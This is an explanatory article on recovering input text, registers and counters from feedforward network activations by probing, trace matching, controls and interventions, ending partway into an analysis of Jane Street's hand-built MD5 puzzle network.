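# Recovering input text, registers and counters from the intermediate activations of feedforward networks

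## What it means for a layer to hold an input, a register or a counter

A feedforward neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Values move only forward, and the network has no memory apart from the numbers in the current layer. Anyone who runs the network can record those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, search the recordings for quantities they recognise, such as the original input, a variable of a known algorithm or a running count.

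Let x be the input and set h₀ = x. Layer l computes hₗ = ReLU(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where Wₗ is a table of weights, bₗ is a list of offsets called biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of hₗ is the activation of one neuron for the input x. The final layer usually has no ReLU, so the output can be negative.

A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs, so text must first be converted into a list of numbers of that length. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network that the trading firm built by hand as a puzzle. The network computes MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) explains that it has 55 inputs, each holding one character's ASCII code, with zeros in the unused places. The text "dog" enters as 100,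 111, 103 and then 52 zeros.

Three kinds of value recur in such searches. A register is a fixed group of neurons that together hold one value of a computation, often one bit per neuron. Rivest's *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* defines the four values MD5 works on, A, B, C and D, as 32-bit registers, so 32 neurons with activations of 0 or 1 can hold A. A counter records how many of something there are. For the input "dog", a neuron with activation 3 could hold the number of characters. A sentinel is a reserved value that marks a boundary or condition. The first zero after "dog" can mark the end of the text, because no ordinary character has the code 0.

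The word "register" comes from computer hardware, where a register keeps its value until the program overwrites it. A feedforward network has no such storage, so if layer 40 is to contain a value that layer 3 computed, the weights of every layer in between have to copy it. A neuron can easily copy a value v that is never negative if its only nonzero incoming weight is 1 and its bias is 0, because it then outputs ReLU(v) = v. A solver of the Jane Street puzzle found that in about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied values this way.

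### Four claims

"The layer holds the value" can mean at least four things. Here v(x) is the value, for example the number of characters in the text x.

- The layer determines the value. Some function g, however complicated, satisfies g(hₗ(x)) = v(x) for every permitted input x. Equivalently, two inputs that produce the same activations never differ in v.
- A simple reader can extract it. Now g has to come from a small class that the researcher names in advance. The usual class is the linear probe, a separate small model, trained on recorded activations, that takes a weighted sum of them and applies an offset or a threshold.
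- The layer stores it verbatim. Particular neurons equal the value, or its bits, up to a fixed and known encoding such as a constant offset or a flip of every bit.
- The network uses it. If an experimenter changes the activations that carry the value in the middle of a run, later layers and the output change as the new value predicts. Such a change is an intervention.

If a neuron stores a value verbatim, the value can be recovered with a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and if a weighted sum recovers a value, the layer determines it. Neither converse holds. An encrypted letter determines its plain text, but no linear probe will recover the text from it. A weighted sum can also produce a value that no single neuron contains.

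None of the other three implies use, because a layer can store a value perfectly while nothing downstream depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

The list requires a "known" encoding for verbatim storage because any reversible scrambling is an encoding, so without that word verbatim storage would mean the same as determination. Determination is defined over "every permitted input", so it depends on which inputs are permitted. A layer can determine a value on the texts in a test set but not on texts outside that set.

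### Three bits worked by hand

All four claims differ in a network small enough to check on paper. It takes three bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The hidden layer has three neurons, with activations ReLU(s), ReLU(s−1) and ReLU(s−2). The first equals s because s is never negative. The output is s − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(s−2).

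| Inputs | s | ReLU(s−1) | ReLU(s−2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron is a counter, and it stores the count of ones verbatim.

No neuron stores the parity, because no column of activations is 0, 1, 0, 1. But the output formula is a weighted sum of the three activations, so a linear probe on this layer can read the parity without error. No linear probe can read it from the raw bits, even though they determine it. Suppose a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + c were positive for odd inputs and zero or negative for even ones. Then w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both positive (inputs 100 and 010), so w₁ + w₂ + 2c is positive. But c and w₁ + w₂ + c are both at most zero (inputs 000 and 110), so w₁ + w₂ + 2c is at most zero, a contradiction. A linear probe on the count neuron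 alone also fails, because no single threshold on s separates 0 and 2 from 1 and 3.

The layer does not preserve the individual bits. Inputs 110 and 101 both give the activations (2, 1, 0), so nothing that reads these activations can tell the two inputs apart. A probe can still score well above chance on a lost bit. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the rule "x₁ is 1 when s is at least 2" is right for six of them, or 75%. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where a probe for a word's grammatical category may rely on the word's identity and infer the category from it.

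The best threshold rule for predicting parity from the count neuron s alone, "odd when s is at most 1", is also right for six of the eight inputs. A linear reader of s therefore gets 75% accuracy both on parity, which s determines, and on a value that s has lost, so imperfect accuracy doesn't show whether s determines a value.

This arrangement can also arise through training. In their early work on backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks on parity problems of two to eight bits and found that the hidden units encoded how many inputs were on, but not which ones. One unit came on if at least one input was on, the next if at least two were, and so on. Output weights of alternating sign turned this count into the parity. In one four-bit run the hidden units counted the zeros instead, so recovering the number of ones would have meant subtracting the count from four.

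*Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) shows that at most k + 1 ReLU neurons, all reading the same sum, are enough to compute the parity of k bits. Training may not find that solution. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a four-neuron ReLU network that computes three-bit parity from the sum, but reports that none of the networks trained for the paper learned this solution. A trained network may therefore not contain a counter, even when a counter would need few neurons.

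### Stored and unused

If we add three more neurons to the hidden layer, with activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ and outgoing weights of zero, the layer stores the whole input, and a linear probe can read every bit with perfect accuracy. The output stays the same, even if an experimenter sets the three copies to other values during a run. The network still depends on the input, since the count comes from it, but it does not depend on these copies. A claim that a network uses a value therefore has to specify the activations as well as the value.

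Interventions on the other three neurons do change the output, but the neurons have to be changed together. Suppose an input has s = 2, so that the activations are (2, 1, 0), and the experimenter wants the network to act as if the count were 1. Changing only the first neuron gives (1, 1, 0) and an output of −1, which no real input produces. Setting all three to (1, 0, 0) gives the correct parity of 1. The first neuron stores the count exactly, but the count affects the output through all three, so an intervention that doesn't update them consistently creates a state that no real input would produce.

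In trained networks too, the activations from which a probe can read a value may not be the ones the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, which it did with 100% test accuracy. A vision transformer keeps one vector of activations for each patch of the image and one for the whole image. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced such a patch's activations with those from an image with a different count, the prediction stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet moving one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image shifted the prediction from 1 to 2.

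The middle-layer result is the more surprising one. Huang and Chang used linear probes that read one patch at a time, so the count may well have been present across several patches or in a form that a weighted sum misses. The result therefore shows only that a weak probe score doesn't prove that a network ignores a value.

The opposite mistake, assuming that a network uses a property because a probe for it scores highly, is probably more common. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says this mistake arises because researchers train the probe after the network and score it without reference to the task the network learned. He also reports an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network with its task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*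 (2025) concludes that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and should confirm them with interventions.

### Information and ease of reading

Layer l depends only on layer l−1, so if two inputs produce the same activations at one layer, they produce the same activations at every later layer. In the three-neuron version of the parity network, for example, no choice of later weights could recover which two bits were on in 110.

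Information theory gives this a quantity. The mutual information I(T; R) is the average reduction in uncertainty about T, in bits, that comes from knowing R. With eight equally likely inputs, the input carries 3 bits of uncertainty, and the three hidden neurons retain about 1.81 of them. They retain the full 1 bit about the parity but only about 0.31 bits about x₁. The data-processing inequality states that for any function c, I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)): processing can lose information and cannot add any. If c is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same result, it loses nothing either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove this in one line by applying the inequality twice, once to c and once to its inverse:

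I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) ≥ I(T; c⁻¹(c(R))) = I(T; R).

Both ends are the same, so all the terms are equal.

An injective re-encoding can still change how hard a value is to read. For example, a single neuron with activation n = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ can replace the three input bits without losing information, because n takes a different value from 0 to 7 for each input. The threshold n ≥ 4 recovers x₁, but no threshold recovers x₃, which is 1 exactly when n is odd. A linear probe therefore cannot read x₃ from the neuron, even though the neuron stores n verbatim. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which a code that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as a language model's representation of the sentence, but is far less useful.

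Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that responds to this difference. Fix a class V of permitted readers, each of which turns activations into a probability for every possible value of Y. The class must include readers that ignore the activations. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average of −log(probability given to the true value) that any reader in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) as the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference,

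I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible reader, but computation can increase it when V is restricted. In Xu and colleagues' example, a class of ordinary text-reading models gets almost no information from an encrypted message but a good deal from the decrypted one.

The parity network shows the same increase on a small scale. Let V be the linear readers that convert a weighted sum into a probability through the standard logistic curve. The usable information about the parity is 0 from the raw bits, because each bit is 1 in exactly half of the odd inputs and half of the even ones, so the best such reader ignores them all. It is also 0 from the count neuron alone. A threshold on that neuron was right for 75% of inputs, but a logistic reader built on it is most confident at 000 and 111, the two inputs it gets wrong. From all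 three hidden neurons, the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in all three cases. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the increase is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Researchers disagree about which quantity a probe should estimate. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest available probe, since any weaker one underestimates the mutual information. They accept that if a language model gives every sentence a distinct representation, a perfect probe reveals facts about language but none about the model. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information was never the goal, and treat the class of probes as a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a value. Both powerful and linear probes are useful for recovering an input or a register. If a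 powerful probe succeeds, the layer retains the value in some form, possibly one that nothing else in the network could use. Success with a linear probe shows that the form is also simple. A linear probe can fail, as it does on the parity of three raw bits, even though the value may still be there in full.

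## How recorded activations are searched for known values

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides interpretability work into reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the parts of a network and work out what each one does, while in concept-based interpretability they start with a quantity the network might compute and look for the parts that correspond to it. Searching for a register or a counter is mostly concept-based, since the researcher knows the value and is looking for where it is stored. Search methods differ in how much they assume about the form the value takes.

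### Looking at the numbers

The easiest method is to run the network on a few inputs, record the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, and inspect it. Integers are the first thing to check for. Alex, the student who solved the Jane Street puzzle, saw from the last layer that all the weights were integers. Integer weights and inputs make every activation an integer, which allows exact comparisons. In a trained network, the same bit might appear as 0.97 on one input and 1.02 on another, so the researcher has to choose a tolerance.

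Repeated columns can also point to duplicate neurons. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias have the same activation on every input, so a researcher can merge them. Alex reduced the puzzle network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000 by merging such neurons and removing those that only passed a value along. Matching activations on the recorded inputs alone are weaker grounds for merging, because the neurons may differ on another input.

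To find copies of the input, the researcher compares each column with the columns of input characters. For the input "dog", a neuron with activation 111, the code for "o", might be a copy of that character or might have reached 111 some other way. Changing one character at a time usually shows which. If replacing "o" with "i" moves the neuron to 105, the code for "i", and changes to the other characters do not affect it, the neuron behaves as a copy on those tests.

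Researchers can find only what they recognise by inspection. Alex spent hours tracing connections by hand and made no progress until he guessed that the network computed a hash function. Trained networks are even harder to inspect because their single neurons often respond to several unrelated features.

### Trace matching

Trace matching automates the comparison, but the researcher needs a program that computes the same intermediate values as the network. Alex had Google's language model Gemini write one for MD5. He stored the sequence of values that each variable took, then searched the network's 32 repeated blocks for matching sequences. Some ranges of neurons matched a variable exactly, while others held intermediate results.

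1. Choose N inputs and run the reference program on each. For every bit of every variable, write down its N values in order. This list is the bit's trace.
2. Run the network on the same inputs in the same order, and record the trace of each of its M neurons.
3. Store the neuron traces in a lookup table and look up each bit's trace in it. Look up the flipped trace as well, and for a counter the trace shifted by a constant.
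4. Test every match on new inputs and discard those that fail.

In a search over millions of neurons, some will match a known value by accident if too few inputs are tested. If a bit is 1 on half of all inputs and a neuron outputs 0 or 1 independently of it, the two agree on any one input with probability 1/2, and on all of N independent inputs with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The expected number of false matches among M such neurons is M × 2⁻ᴺ. For M = 2,000,000, this is about 1.9 at N = 20 and about 0.000002 at N = 40.

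The formula holds even if the neurons depend on one another, because expectations add regardless. Dependence does make false matches occur in groups, so 500 matching neurons that all copy the same value count as one coincidence. Searching for 2,000 bits in both their plain and flipped forms multiplies the expected number of false matches by 4,000, to about 0.007 at N = 40. Every ten further inputs divide that number by 1,024.

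Finding a neuron that holds a counter takes fewer test inputs than finding one that holds a bit, because an unrelated neuron is less likely to match a counter by chance. The probability of a chance match on one input is at most the frequency of the counter's most common value. If text lengths are spread evenly over the 56 values from 0 to 55, five inputs reduce the expected number of false matches among 2 million neurons to at most 0.004.

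Rare values need many more random inputs. If a bit is 1 on only 1% of inputs, it is 0 on all of 40 random inputs with probability 67%, and then it matches every neuron that was inactive on all of them. An unrelated neuron that is also active on 1% of inputs agrees with the bit 98% of the time, so it takes about 1,400 random inputs to make false matches as unlikely as 40 do for the balanced bit. If the inputs are chosen so that the bit is 1 on 20 and 0 on 20, those 40 are enough, because an unrelated neuron then matches with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, however often it is active.

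A constant matches every neuron that always has that value, no matter how many inputs the researcher tries, so finding it requires following the weights instead.

A recorded activation can also match the wrong variable because that variable is correlated with the right one. For example, the length of a text equals the number of letters in it whenever the text has no spaces, digits or punctuation. If two variables differ on 1% of inputs, there is a 67% chance that they agree on all 40 of 40 random inputs, but the input "a b" separates length (3) from letter count (2).

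Trace matching finds only values stored verbatim. It finds no match for a value that appears only as a weighted sum of several neurons, such as the parity in the three-neuron network.

### Linear probes in full

A linear probe drops the requirement that one neuron holds the value. Let h be the vector of activations and y the bit. The probe computes p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = w·h + c, and treats p as the probability that y = 1. Training adjusts w and c to minimise the logistic loss over the N training inputs,

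L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The probe predicts 1 when z is positive. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.

For a counter n, the usual choice is least squares. The probe predicts n̂ = w·h + c, with w and c chosen to minimise Σ(n − n̂)². The standard score is

R² = 1 − Σ(n − n̂)² / Σ(n − n̄)²,

where n̄ is the average of n. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. High values can flatter a counter. If lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 55, their variance is about 261, so an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of 1.6 characters. A researcher who claims to have recovered the length should also report how often the rounded prediction is exactly right.

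Recovering text requires one classifier per character position. From the recorded activation vector h, the classifier for position j computes a score z_k = w_k·h + c_k for each possible character k and gives it probability e^(z_k) divided by the sum of all these exponentials. Late positions are mostly padding in short texts, so a classifier that always predicts "empty" can score well there. With 99% accuracy at each of 55 positions and independent errors, only 58% of whole texts are recovered correctly.

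All these scores must be measured on inputs that were not used to train the probe. A linear probe on d activations has d + 1 adjustable weights, so it can usually fit any set of numbers when there are no more than d + 1 training inputs. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with one linear probe per layer of a language model, trained to predict carries and result digits and scored on a strictly separate test set. The paper treats accuracy at or near 100% as a sign that the layer clearly represents the value. Of the four claims above, such accuracy establishes that the value is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it.

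One held-out score may not be enough either. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) notes that probe accuracies often vary sharply across datasets and random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. Retraining the probe several times takes little compute.

### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe puts at least one layer of its own neurons between the activations and the prediction. It makes sense when a linear probe has failed and the researcher has reason to expect a more complicated encoding. It is also better than a linear probe for arguing that a layer has lost a value.

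*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a large accuracy gap between two kinds of probes that predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's eventual answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe reached 31.85%, while an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give different positions in the text, reached 87.98%.

When a probe recovers a value from a layer's activations, either the layer or the probe itself may have computed it. For example, if a layer only copies x₁, x₂ and x₃, a nonlinear probe with three hidden neurons can reproduce the whole parity network on top of that layer and score 100%, even though the layer computes no parity.

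An equation that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes to Zhu and Rudzicz separates the two contributions. If R is the layer's activations, the average loss of any probe for Y is

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + error,

where H(Y) is the uncertainty of the label before anyone looks at the activations, I(Y; R) is the mutual information, and the error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. A lower loss can come from a more informative layer or from a better probe. Comparing two probes on the same layer holds the information fixed and reveals a difference in error, but comparing two layers with the same probe can change both terms.

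Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, reconstruct the input of an image-network layer from its output. They use least squares first, then probes with added nonlinear parts of increasing width. Each nonlinear probe starts from the least-squares solution, so any improvement comes from the added part. Where the layer narrows its input, wider probes kept improving the reconstruction, so the researchers treat each score as a lower bound on recoverability.

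Sometimes a probe fails because the network hasn't kept the value. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained transformers to follow the running product of a sequence of permutations. In one task there were 12 possible products, which fall into three classes of four. The network picked the correct class 99.96% of the time but the exact product only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. Linear probes also recovered the class but were near chance at identifying the product within it. The network's outputs were almost uniform within each class, which supports the conclusion that it hadn't kept the exact product.

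### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

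| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe could also memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer removed much of this ability while barely lowering its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not consistently help.

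The random tags belong to words, and words recur in the test set. If a researcher instead draws a new random label for every input, no probe can predict the labels of unseen inputs, however powerful. Such a control can still catch mistakes, such as test inputs that also appear in the training set, but it doesn't measure what the probe can compute. *Reasoning Theater* reports that its attention probe scored only 28.24% when trained on random labels, and concludes that the main probe reads out information without performing extra computation. The low score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a probe trained on random labels would fail to predict the real answers even if it could work them out.

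Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe succeeds only by recognising which group a vector belongs to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation vector into another run will help a model solve a task. Vectors from early positions in a text help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 probes outperformed this control. For a character probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among texts of the same length.

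Researchers disagree about whether control tasks measure the right thing. Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines but object to control tasks because they are nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that when a layer makes word identity easy to read, high control accuracy reflects the layer as well as the probe.

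Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next batch. This repeats until all the labels are sent, so a probe that needs many examples before it predicts well uses more bits. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), accuracy at one layer was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, while the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Description length looks like a better measure when accuracies are close to their ceiling, though it still describes the probe and the layer together.

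### Raw inputs, untrained networks and unseen values

The researcher also trains the same probe on the raw input to check whether the value was already easy to read there, which random labels don't test. If the network simply copies a character, the probe scores perfectly on both the input and the hidden layer, so success at the hidden layer shows only that the network kept the character. If a linear probe fails on the input but succeeds on a later layer, as with parity, the layers in between have made the value easier to read.

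For language, the comparison should include crude summaries of the text, such as word counts. In one test, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires probes on a language model to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, requires a stricter comparison, with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

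Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the architecture alone. Random weights can preserve much of the input and even combine it in useful ways, and researchers have found units in untrained networks that respond to particular numbers of objects. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, using 32,054 molecules. The probes could predict the molecules' chemical properties, but an untrained copy of the network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed the network in ways that the probe scores did not reflect.

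This control also exposes a gap in an argument from *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026). The paper bounds how much better than guessing a probe with P bits of adjustable information can fit N random labels. The bound depends on √(P/N), which shrinks as N grows, so a small probe that fits many labels must be getting information from outside its own adjustable bits. The paper attributes that information to the model's parameters, but if the value is easy to compute from the input, the information could equally have come from the input through random weights.

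A single untrained network may give unusually good or bad probe results, so it is better to compare against many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, and measures how far the trained result lies outside their range. This comparison matters for claims that a network learned to represent something. If the question is only whether a value can be recovered, recovering it from an untrained network also counts as a success.

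Testing a probe on lengths or other values absent from its training data checks whether it learned a general rule. For example, a researcher might train a length probe on texts of up to 20 characters and test it on longer ones. A probe that relied on patterns specific to short texts will fail, but a probe may also fail when the layer encodes the length exactly. Suppose neuron k is 1 when the text has at least k characters and 0 otherwise, so that the sum of all the neurons is the length. Neurons 21 and above are always 0 in training. If their probe weights start at zero, they stay at zero, and the probe predicts 20 for every longer text. After such a failure, the researcher therefore needs to retrain the probe on data that covers the full range before concluding that the length is missing.

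### Interventions and their false positives

Even a probe that passes all these controls leaves open whether the network uses the value, and settling that takes an intervention.

One approach is to erase the value. If w contains the probe's weights, replacing h by

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every input. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, repeats this with newly trained probes to remove what linear information remains, and then measures how the network's performance changes. In the parity network, w = (1, −2, 2) reads the parity. For input 100, the activations (1, 0, 0) become (8/9, 2/9, −2/9), and the output falls from 1 to 0. It is now 0 for all eight inputs, so the network gets every odd input wrong. Note that −2/9 is an activation no ReLU neuron can produce.

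Removing any direction may damage a network, so amnesic probing includes a control that removes the same number of directions chosen at random. If performance falls just as far in the control, the drop has little to do with the value. If removing the value's directions leaves performance unchanged, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may have a second copy of the value or another route to the same output.

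The other approach is to replace the relevant part of the activations with the same part from a donor run that had a different value. Zhang and Li did this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. They found a few directions of the hidden state that encoded a class of permutations. When they swapped only those components between two runs and then gave both runs the same remaining inputs, the predictions matched the donor's class. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because the output changes to the specific one expected from the swapped value.

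Even a swap can mislead. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b. Neuron a stores a bit v, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Neuron b is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output. Because b never varies, the training data don't constrain the probe's weight on it, so a probe with random starting weights might end up reading a + b, which equals v on every input. Transferring the component along (1, 1) from a run with v = 1 into a run with v = 0 changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is no longer 0, so the experiment seems to show that the network uses v. Changing a and b separately would show that only b affects the output.

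Nonlinear readers make the problem worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher has in mind. For example, suppose a layer holds copies of three input bits, (x₁, x₂, x₃). A researcher can rewrite them as (parity, x₁, x₂) without losing information, because x₃ can be computed from those three values. Flipping the parity and translating back flips only x₃, so any network that computes parity correctly will now give the opposite output. The intervention works every time, even though the layer contains only the raw bits and the parity exists only in the researcher's rewriting. Restricting the mapping to a simple class, fixed before the experiment, prevents this particular trick, and running the same procedure on an untrained network helps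 to detect others.

### From hidden states to a program

All the methods so far need a value to search for. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for recovering the whole program without one. It works on small recurrent networks. At each step, such a network computes a new hidden state hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) from the old state and the next input, and an output yᵢ = g(hᵢ), where f and g are small feedforward networks with ReLU neurons.

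MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and collects its hidden states from many runs. If the task involves only bits or integers, the states should form a limited set of points, which MIPS tries to label.

To recover bits, MIPS looks for 2ᵇ tight clusters of activations, tries every assignment of the b-bit strings to them, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. To recover integers, it looks for a regular grid. For example, the one-dimensional activations 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the activations are labelled, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and writes the formulas as Python code.

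On binary addition, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry bit. The resulting program adds the numbers digit by digit, as a person would on paper, and stores the carry in a variable. The researchers then used a formal verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not show whether the network itself generalises to all binary numbers.

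MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had already learned perfectly, so the count measures extraction rather than learning. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise put a few states in the wrong place on the grid. It failed on others, such as finding the more frequent of two digits, because the network used continuous quantities where MIPS is designed for discrete ones.

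The labels also aren't unique. Shifting every integer by one gives an equally good grid, and so does replacing the pair (m, n) with (m + n, n). On the task of adding the last five numbers, the program extracted without the simplification steps started its variables at values such as 198 and 483 and combined them in no obvious order. The program extracted with those steps computed the same outputs, but its five variables looked like registers because they held the last five numbers, which it added.

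Michaud and colleagues say their techniques can extend to other architectures, and much of the method applies to a single feedforward layer. A researcher can cluster the layer's activations or look for a grid in them without knowing what the values mean. For example, the activations of the three-neuron parity layer form four points, one for each count. Looking for a grid could reveal a counter even if training had scaled it, shifted it or spread it over several neurons.

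The step from states to a program works less well for feedforward networks. A recurrent network applies the same f at every step, so a single table describes all of them. In a feedforward network each layer has its own weights and needs its own table, and the program has a loop only if the researcher can show that blocks of layers repeat. If layers also carry a copy of the input, almost every text produces its own cluster. Labelling bits also scales badly, since two bits allow 24 assignments of strings to clusters, three allow 40,320 and four about 2 × 10¹³. A 32-bit register is far too large for that search, but trace matching can find it with 40 well-chosen inputs if the researcher already knows which program to run.

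## Jane Street's MD5 network: the message and the working registers

Alex, the student who solved the Jane Street puzzle, began without knowing which program the network ran. Jane Street's puzzle page provided a model file, the sample input "vegetable dog" with its output, 0, and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. The file contained every weight and bias, so Alex could compute any activation. The output alone was little help because the network outputs 0 for almost every text. Jane Street says it released the weights so that solvers would have to work out the mechanism instead of treating the network as a black box.

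Jane Street more likely released the puzzle in February 2025 than in February 2026, the date given in *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, an independent write-up from May 2026. Jane Street's own post says that the firm was thinking about the puzzle "early last year" and published it "last February", and a solver who commented online in 2026 called it last year's puzzle.

### The test in the last two layers

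The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. It receives 16 bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and compares each one with a fixed target byte encoded in its biases. For an incoming byte v and a target x, one neuron from each group takes part, and the last layer gives the three neurons weights of 1, −2 and 1:

E(v) = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

Since v and x are whole numbers, there are three cases.

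- If v is less than x, then v − x + 1 is at most 0. All three neurons output 0, so E(v) = 0.
- If v equals x, the three neurons output 0, 0 and 1, so E(v) = 1.
- If v is greater than x, none of the three sums is negative and ReLU changes nothing. Then E(v) = (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1) = 0.

The last layer adds up E for all 16 bytes and subtracts 15. If every byte matches, the result is 1. If only k bytes match, it is k − 15, which is at most 0.

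The independent write-up reports an output of −15 for every wrong input, where the puzzle page gives 0. A ReLU after the last layer would explain the difference, since it turns negative results into 0. But −15 can't be the output for every wrong input. If the 16 bytes behave like random numbers, about 6% of wrong inputs match at least one target byte by chance and give −14 or more.

This test also rules out the usual way of searching for an input, which is to change it gradually in whatever direction raises the output. E(v) is flat except within one unit of the target, so a byte 40 away from its target gives the same result as one 90 away, and the search has no direction to follow.

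The same flatness destroys most of the information about v. With a target of 100, an incoming byte of 130 produces activations of 29, 30 and 31, which make v easy to work out, but incoming bytes of 20 and 70 both produce 0, 0 and 0. The 48 activations therefore determine whether the 16 bytes are correct, but usually not their values, which have to be read one layer earlier.

### Shrinking the network

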